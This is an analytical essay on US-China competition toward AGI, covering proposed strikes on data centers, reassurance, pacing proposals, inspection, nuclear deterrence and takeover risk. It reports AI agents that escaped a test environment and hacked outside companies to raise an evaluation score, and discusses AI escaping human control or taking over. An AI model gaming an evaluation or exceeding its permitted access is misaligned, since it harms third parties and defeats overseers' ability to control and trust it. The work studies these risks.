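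Resilience calmed the nuclear rivalry because it protected weapons that both sides already had and neither could use to win. But if rivals expect an AGI project to produce a decisive strategic advantage, they might attack it before its protections are finished, as they might attack a bombproof factory being built to make a perfect missile shield. Resilience is therefore safest if AGI would not give a decisive advantage and rivals know it. Frelinger and Mueller themselves trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

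### The Stokes report

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI* applied this argument, which had been about superpowers in general, to American plans against China. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks what the American and Chinese governments would do as one or both of them approached it.

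If China were about to build AGI first, the United States could try diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a trailing country could sabotage the leader's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also notes that conventional weapons could destroy data centers, and he lists preventive strikes before China has AGI as a possibility.

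The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling those strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He has also said that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

Stokes's formal recommendation stops short of bombing. CNAS urges the government to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Stokes concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to steal technological secrets.

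At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify strikes. Officials would also have to choose targets and weapons and judge the risk of a general war. Stokes is asking the government to prepare to decide whether to strike, but is not recommending that it do so. The preparation might make strikes less likely, if officials discovered that they could not tell in time whether China was close to building advanced AI.

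His own analysis gives them reason to expect that. He warns that the stages on the way to AGI may blur together, because its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. He also argues that AGI would not automatically give either country dominance, since a government would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail to. Few governments would risk nuclear war to prevent an advantage that might never appear.

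Stokes's plan also differs from MAIM in its trigger and its target. Its trigger is AGI, a threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too vague. Its target is China, whereas MAIM would restrain whichever country was ahead. The United States is ahead now, so a consistent supporter of MAIM would have to accept that China may threaten American data centers for the same reasons.

Many journalists skipped these distinctions. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the planning exercise as an instruction, and Wilkins summed up the idea as bombing the data centers "to smithereens". The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was closer to what Stokes had said. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected to the idea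 itself, saying that striking data centers because of how China might someday use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

The Chinese news site Guancha made the charge of recklessness in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), and accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, published a fuller text with the same opening, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Its author accepts that a think tank's report is not American policy, but says that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war.

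Hendrycks and his co-authors would want a threat to make China more careful about one especially dangerous kind of research. These articles mention no such research, or anything China could stop doing to avoid an attack. Later in September, the two governments still agreed to hold their Super Intelligence Dialogue, where they could discuss such limits directly.

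## The case for reassuring rivals and slowing down together

A government that fears an attack on its AI projects can try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. It can persuade them that they will survive if it succeeds, protect its projects so well that sabotage would achieve little, or agree with them to slow down.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for a state using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its rivals' survival, which is what those rivals fear most. They want the United States to consider promising never to do this, even if AI made it easy. They call this strategy restraint and argue that it is in the country's own interest, because a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won.

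To see when a rival would believe such a promise, they model a leading country that is either restrained or aggressive and a rival that cannot tell which. The rival can start a war now, in which both sides lose the same amount, or wait until the leader has its advantage. Suppose each side would lose 4 in a war. If an aggressive leader trampled the rival, the leader would gain 10 and the rival would lose 10. The rival should then attack if it thinks it is more than 40% likely to be trampled.

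The leading country can commit itself to a promise by ensuring that it would be penalized for breaking it. A president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the vow would anger voters and allies. If that anger reduces the payoff from trampling other countries' sovereignty from 10 to 7, an aggressive leader still gains by doing it. The penalty would have to reach 10 to stop it, and Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation alone would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominates the world has less need of anyone's goodwill.

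A leader can also try to signal restraint with a sunk cost, which is money it spends now and cannot recover whatever it does later. An expensive engagement ring shows sincerity only if a fortune hunter would not think it worth the price, and one who is after a large enough estate will buy it too. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 4 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 14 because peace also gives it the chance to trample the rival. The rival therefore learns nothing about the leader's intentions from seeing it pay.

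Patell and Guest name two things that make all such promises harder to believe. First, power shifts, so a penalty that looks ruinous today may be trivial for a country that AI has made many times richer. Second, intentions change. A rival that trusts one president still has to worry about the next, and about what the current one will want once dominance is within reach.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

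### A rule written into the AI

The most reassuring promise would be one that the leader could not break. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers could attempt one through the documents that set out how their AI should behave, often called model specifications. They could add respect for other states' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter, and train their models to follow it. If a later president ordered the AI to plan a cyberattack that would bring down a foreign government, it would refuse.

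To rely on that refusal, China would have to know that the AI obeys the rule even when skilled operators try to get around it, which no developer can yet guarantee. It would also have to know that the American military is using the same version, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can cheaply train the refusals away. Finally, it would have to rule out a second model in a secret data center. Inspectors can test a model they are shown, but proving that no hidden one exists might require them to track most of the computing power in the United States.

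Even an AI that always followed a rule against attacking might help build a successor without the rule, or invent something in ordinary research that people could turn into a weapon. The first problem doesn't arise with the electronic locks used to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches, because warheads don't design their replacements. Solving it for AI would require each system to pass the rule on to its successor, and people to be unable to remove it. People would then lose some of their power to correct AI systems, which they would need if an AI turned out to have other, unintended aims.

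A weaker rule might still help a little. In the earlier example, a government that was 70% sure of each of the three steps to being trampled put the chance of all three at 34%, just enough to justify an attack. If a published rule, with a public procedure for changing it, lowered its estimate for the third step to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 29% and the government would wait. Patell and Guest think several modest measures together could have this effect, including a requirement to consult Congress before any first strike. But Hegseth's order to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts moves American policy in the opposite direction.

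### Making an attack useless

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three approaches. A government can "protect and preempt" by hiding, hardening and duplicating its facilities, or by destroying the attacker's weapons first. It can "threaten and respond" by promising retaliation. Or it can "reassure and reward" by making peace more attractive, which matters because desperate governments sometimes start wars they are likely to lose, as Japan did in 1941.

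A government pays for protection in advance, and an attacker will look for whatever it left unprotected. Protection also discourages an attacker only if each attempt takes effort or carries risk. A hacker who can easily and safely try a hundred times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Retaliation works well against missiles, whose origin is obvious, but poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance depends on reputation, and Mueller warns that a country's reputation changes slowly.

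The three approaches can also conflict, since a country cannot hide its data centers from saboteurs while opening them to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favors measures that do little harm to the other aims, such as spare capacity and better methods of tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because companies also make them to attract investors.

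Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with new defenses against whatever weapons an adversary's AI makes possible. Its purpose is to avoid disaster whoever comes first, rather than to win the race or slow it.

If those defenses worked, coming second would be less frightening, and countries could have less reason to race. In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, a country that accelerated gained 1.6 and gave up 1. If better defenses raised the value of second place from 2 to 6, the gain would fall to 0.8, less than the 1 it gave up, and mutual restraint would become stable. A country can also build such defenses without inspecting anyone or waiting for an agreement.

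In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual promises as well as resilience. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, while both improve their intelligence gathering and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic by relying on the constant threat of first strikes.

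Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. In the meantime, he worries more about terrorists with engineered diseases and AI systems that cause harm on their own. A strike on Chinese data centers would prevent neither. He admits that governments might think differently if a single decisive threshold appeared. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear would be such a threshold, so Mazarr's plan is safest if they are wrong about how fast it would happen.

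### The companies ask for brakes

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

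A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days afterward, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both men's companies endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, which they said did not exist, SiliconANGLE reported. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Competitors can agree to develop them before agreeing on who would slow down first. Nobody has to verify anything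 at this stage, which probably made the letter easier for competitors to support.

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would control the pace together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable.

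The speed limit is the most concrete of these. A company with a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.)

Evaluators inside a company could check both promises by looking at which models its researchers use and how it uses its chips. Without a clear definition of a new model, though, the company could present a large improvement as a small update. A government could require the same checks at every company in its territory, but evaluators at an American company such as Anthropic could not check a laboratory in Beijing.

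### The charge of regulatory capture

The November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warn more generally that rules presented as responsible can protect the leading companies and keep newcomers out.

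The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. But a waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because that company gains most from using it. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to the Reuters report that Parekh cites.

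Anthropic's choice to wait 14 days alone, while asking for a law that would make everyone wait at least 60, does not reveal its motives, because a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same as one that wanted to look responsible without giving up much. It matters more who would write and enforce the rules. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the laboratories to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately. This would be quicker than legislation, but the laboratories would be judging their own compliance.

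### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi took a small step toward coordination in September 2026. Besides planning the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither government can use the hotline to check for incidents the other doesn't report. But if a Chinese training run failed for no clear reason, or an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, a call might stop China from assuming that the US government had attacked.

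Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said both sides saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

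That promise would be hard to check even if it were put in writing. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch it from one to the other by changing its software.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military forms look alike, and both countries use it throughout their economies and armed forces. With minor changes, a drone network that monitors crops could scout a battlefield. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it occupies a few special buildings, and an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival could therefore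 give away valuable secrets.

They propose making military uses of AI easier to recognize, without restricting AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct chips and isolated networks, and design it so that people can understand its decisions. Members would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules.

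There is a precedent for making weapons easier to tell apart from similar technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles to hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground. They did this to protect the missiles, but it also made the two easy to distinguish.

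Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are valuable customers and exclusion is expensive. American chemical manufacturers took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out might have cost them $600 million a year.

An auditor could confirm that a marked system is military, but not that every unmarked system is civilian. The cartel would also do little about an AI that escapes control, since the most capable models come from commercial laboratories and would carry no military mark. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that a cartel is possible only if secret cheating brings a small, brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its adversaries. Where those conditions hold, rivals already have much less reason to attack one another.

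### A treaty to stop

Researchers at MIRI want to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to control it. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computation that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train its 2023 model GPT-4. They would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in registered, monitored buildings. People could keep using existing AI.

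The treaty partly avoids the dead zone because inspectors would mostly count and monitor chips, without having to decide whether a model is military. Advanced chips come from very few factories, so governments could track new ones fairly well, but they would find it harder to locate all the chips that companies have already bought.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and this ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Without a large data center, a few people can work out a better training method that lets a developer do more with the computing power the treaty allows. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The drafters accept that such advances could weaken the treaty and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. Like the employees who signed the July letter, MIRI's researchers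 want governments to prepare the means to stop before agreeing to do so.

### Trusting a rival that nobody can watch

Aschenbrenner objects that a rival could race in secret during a slowdown, and this objection applies to every version of a joint slowdown. The temptation to cheat is also greatest when AGI is near.

Amodei's proposal requires little trust. The United States would slow down by no more than its lead and keep restricting China's supply of chips, so China would gain less by cheating. This works only while the lead lasts, and China already resents the export controls. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see an offer to cooperate on those terms as a request to stay behind.

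Supporters of inspection reply that it does not have to be perfect, as long as it exposes a cheat before the cheat can win. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs a year to gain a decisive lead, they have a 72% chance of finding it in time. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 27%, and they would need about a 34% chance each month to bring it back to 72%. Governments would therefore find it easier to rely on a slowdown that began well before AI could speed up its own development. Strict limits on chips would also help, by slowing a secret project down.

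Another reply is that a secret AI project might produce a system its builders could not control, whereas a country that cheated on a nuclear treaty could expect its hidden warheads to work as intended. Secrecy would make losing control more likely because fewer outsiders could check the work. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat. But one that trusted its engineers would not be deterred, and if they were wrong, a country that had kept the agreement could suffer as much as the cheater.

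## The case that nobody can win outright

A secret AI project is frightening mainly because it might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Some scholars doubt that any project could. They expect advanced AI to make countries richer and better armed, but not to let the first country that builds it dominate the rest. If they are right, there is much less reason to race, and less reason to sabotage whoever is ahead.

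### What AI would have to do to nuclear weapons

Much of the case that a declining state might attack comes from James Fearon's theory of war. But in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could shift power between nuclear states enough to justify panic. He points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet no country can safely invade it because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By the same logic, an AI boom that made the United States many times richer would not let it conquer China.

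Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. To escape the auction, a country would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

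A disarming attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. If a country hides 100 weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. Raising the chance per weapon to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk that something survives to retaliate. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the same software might track every submarine, so a single mistake could make the whole attack fail. Decoys make the attacker's job harder. If the defender adds 900 convincing ones and the attacker can hit only 900 of the 1,000 targets, it has less than one chance in 30,000 of hitting every real weapon.

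Nobody could rehearse such an attack either. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike would happen at most once. An AI could simulate the strike using guesses about the enemy, but Fearon thinks the AI's owners would struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

An AI might instead hack the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon proposes isolating those networks more rigorously from outside computers and protecting radio messages with codes on paper. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered.

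Fearon considers a perfect defense even less likely. Some hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can deliver bombs without missiles, perhaps by smuggling them in as drugs are. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. These measures would preserve deterrence, but Fearon acknowledges that they have drawbacks. For example, a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb in one of its ports would worry about the balance of power.

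Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, which they discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that if AI undermined deterrence, one country could gain unmatched power to coerce the others. They doubt that AI will do this soon, though they think it could make nuclear rivalry more dangerous in other ways.

Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could make a successful first strike possible. Almost every countermeasure that Fearon lists takes years to build, and a country far behind in AI might not know which ones it needed. But the attacker would also need years to build the necessary sensors and missiles, and satellites might detect some of them. Fearon's argument is therefore strong against a lead of a few months but weaker against one of several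 years.

Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, a power he considers fanciful. He objects that if people may imagine any power for AI, the only sensible policy is to destroy such research everywhere. Racing for that power would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on aims of their own, so his case covers what one state could do to another but not what the AI might do to both.

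Nuclear weapons also don't protect a government from every kind of defeat. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. Nuclear-armed submarines would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who expected AI to ruin their economy or turn their people against them.

Being first could also matter in smaller wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Over time, though, he expects AI to favor defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors would make them easier to hit.

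### Inventing a technology and using it

A weapon designed by AI, however good, is useless until factories produce it and soldiers learn to use it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on this kind of delay. He argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century partly because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools across its economy.

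The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around electric motors and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes could kill people.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the contest between the United States and China into five races, which Jackson (2026) describes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*: to build AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to supply it to the rest of the world, to use it in the military and intelligence services, and to avoid a disaster caused by careless competition. A country could win one and lose another. Jackson also borrows Ding's image of a sprint to build advanced AI, followed by a marathon to put it to use.

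Jackson, a RAND researcher, adds that accidents could decide the marathon. Suppose one country starts using advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units of benefit a year from it, but the early country loses 4 a year to accidents and the later one loses only 2. The later country's total catches up after its sixth year of use, then pulls ahead.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only about a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents and one in five said they had mature rules for governing them. Hegseth's deadline for deploying new models suggests that governments may move faster, but installing a model is much easier than reorganizing an army around it.

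The diffusion argument explains wealth better than weapons. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after its first test, without first spreading nuclear technology through its economy. A cyberweapon may not even need a factory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The same example suggests that the leader may not be the only one with such weapons for long.

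AI might also speed up its own adoption by redesigning factories and training staff. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that customers, courts and safety inspectors would still slow it down. But a country with a decisive advantage in developing AI could stop its rivals from adopting it at all, so the diffusion argument alone can't rule out such an advantage.

### The trouble with calling it an arms race

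Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition did not fit the usual definition of an arms race. Countries in an arms race increase military spending unusually fast, and spending on military AI was then a small part of defense budgets. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre's main worry was that governments would rush unsafe systems into service for fear that rivals would do so first.

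Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had gone further in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages fear and makes cooperation harder. If enough officials believe the talk, they may start a race.

Whether calling the contest a race can start one depends on which game the countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would race whatever anyone called it, but in a coordination game, a speech that convinces each side that the other is racing could be enough to make them race. Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that distrust each other shows the same effect.

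Events have made this claim harder to test. American officials now speak openly of an arms race, and China is hurrying to catch up in chips. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh may have been right that the label has power, or it may have described a rivalry that already existed. Dropping the phrase now would not restore the chip trade or persuade generals to ignore each other's plans.

### How far ahead the leaders are

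*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

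On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the best Chinese model on this list trailed the American frontier by about three months. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, led the closed models with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

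The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, but Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That earlier date is more relevant to a contest between countries, and it reduces the lag at launch to 52 days.

Other measurements give larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be fairer because developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident.

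The gap can also change quickly. When Kimi launched, it scored 55 on a separate index of current models, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models explain at least part of the change, but Raschka notes that the index's tests change between versions.

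These figures compare only publicly available models, and American and Chinese laboratories may both have better ones they have not released. Still, the public evidence points to a lead of months rather than years. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's assumption, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time.

### Whether a lead could widen

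A three-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

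A follower that stayed exactly three months behind on the same curve would have trailed by about 0.006 at the old pace and would trail by 0.039 at the new one. The leader would have a much larger advantage during those three months, even though the delay hadn't changed. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks can therefore be right about the danger of a sudden jump even if nobody ever gets years ahead.

It is less clear whether the new pace will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a simpler explanation for it: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then used two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump doesn't mean that OpenAI's research has become faster, and progress should slow once the company has used up the backlog.

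The measurements also leave out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. OpenAI tested the models on only a small sample of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and expects progress to keep accelerating.

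The most important question is whether AI is now speeding up the work of building its successors. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of Anthropic's acceleration but found no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same technique as OpenAI, training models to reason at length. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, Anthropic's did the same about a year later, and each company sped up once.

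Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none. A second acceleration driven by AI researchers remains possible, but a steeper curve alone would not prove that one has begun.

Even without such a feedback loop, closed laboratories may have advantages that are hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these laboratories could continually train their models on user feedback, which developers that release their weights may never see. A laboratory can also keep its best model for its own research. Pachocki's data include an internal OpenAI model that predicts text better than anything the company has released.

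Followers have advantages too. They can learn from published research, hire people who know the methods and train their own models on a leader's outputs. The size of a future lead may therefore depend on how well the leader keeps secrets.

### What would settle the question

If OpenAI's curve is still falling at the new rate late in 2027, gw's backlog will no longer be a good explanation. Comparing the laboratories' unreleased models would show the real gap better than any public index. Kaplan (2026) has now published Anthropic's curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But the two curves show each company's pace better than the distance between them, because companies split text into units differently and test on different data.

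The gap may get harder to measure. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

Governments could test the nuclear part of the argument on their own forces. The US Navy could ask the strongest available AI to find its submarines, using only the information an enemy might have. A success would be an urgent warning, though a failure would not prove that next year's model would also fail. Adoption is simpler to test. If an army could turn a new model into working weapons and trained units within a few months, the diffusion argument would be much weaker.

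Until there are answers, governments will act on guesses. Vaynman and Volpe expect uncertainty to encourage caution, because a country that cannot tell how long its lead will last has less reason to gamble on it. That may be true of the leader, but Mueller is more concerned with what rivals believe, and Brundage warns that a state expecting its deterrent to fail soon may feel an "imperative to strike first".

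Mistaken beliefs can also make nuclear forces less safe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments' beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk they will take in adding AI to nuclear systems. A government that overestimated its rival's AI might automate its own warning systems before the automation was reliable, and then receive a false alarm. Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm China, but his argument will avert a preventive attack only if China's leaders believe it.

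## The case that the AI itself would win

Fearon considers what a state could do to its rivals with AI that obeys it. Other writers think superintelligence could defeat any army, including that of the country that built it. If they are right, a race to superintelligence may have no human winner.

In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark contrasts an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think the race to superintelligence is almost certainly a suicide race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behavior scores well, without directly choosing its aims, and that nobody can reliably read those aims from the result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect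 a superintelligence built this way to pursue aims that have little to do with human welfare, and to use up what people need to live.

### Why being first might gain nothing

How the possibility of an AI takeover affects a race depends on how likely the AI is to escape control. Suppose a country's payoff is 10 if it controls the first superintelligence, 0 if its rival does and 5 if neither builds one. If the AI takes over, both countries get −10, whoever built it.

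| Chance that the AI escapes control | Value of building if the rival holds back (holding back too is worth 5) | Gain from beating a rival that will build anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | −10 | 0 |

If the risk is below 25%, a country gains by building even when its rival holds back, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 25%, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country does better to hold back if its rival does too. A country still has a reason to race a rival that is determined to build, but that reason weakens as the risk grows and disappears at 100%. A government that fully believed Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have no reason to race. One that put the risk at 50% would want an agreement, but might still race if it couldn't get one.

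*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a high risk of losing control of the AI, though it doesn't estimate that risk. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but an AI strong enough to overwhelm every foreign military could overwhelm its owner's too. The advantage would also have to come quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would leave engineers little time to replace control methods that worked only on weaker systems.

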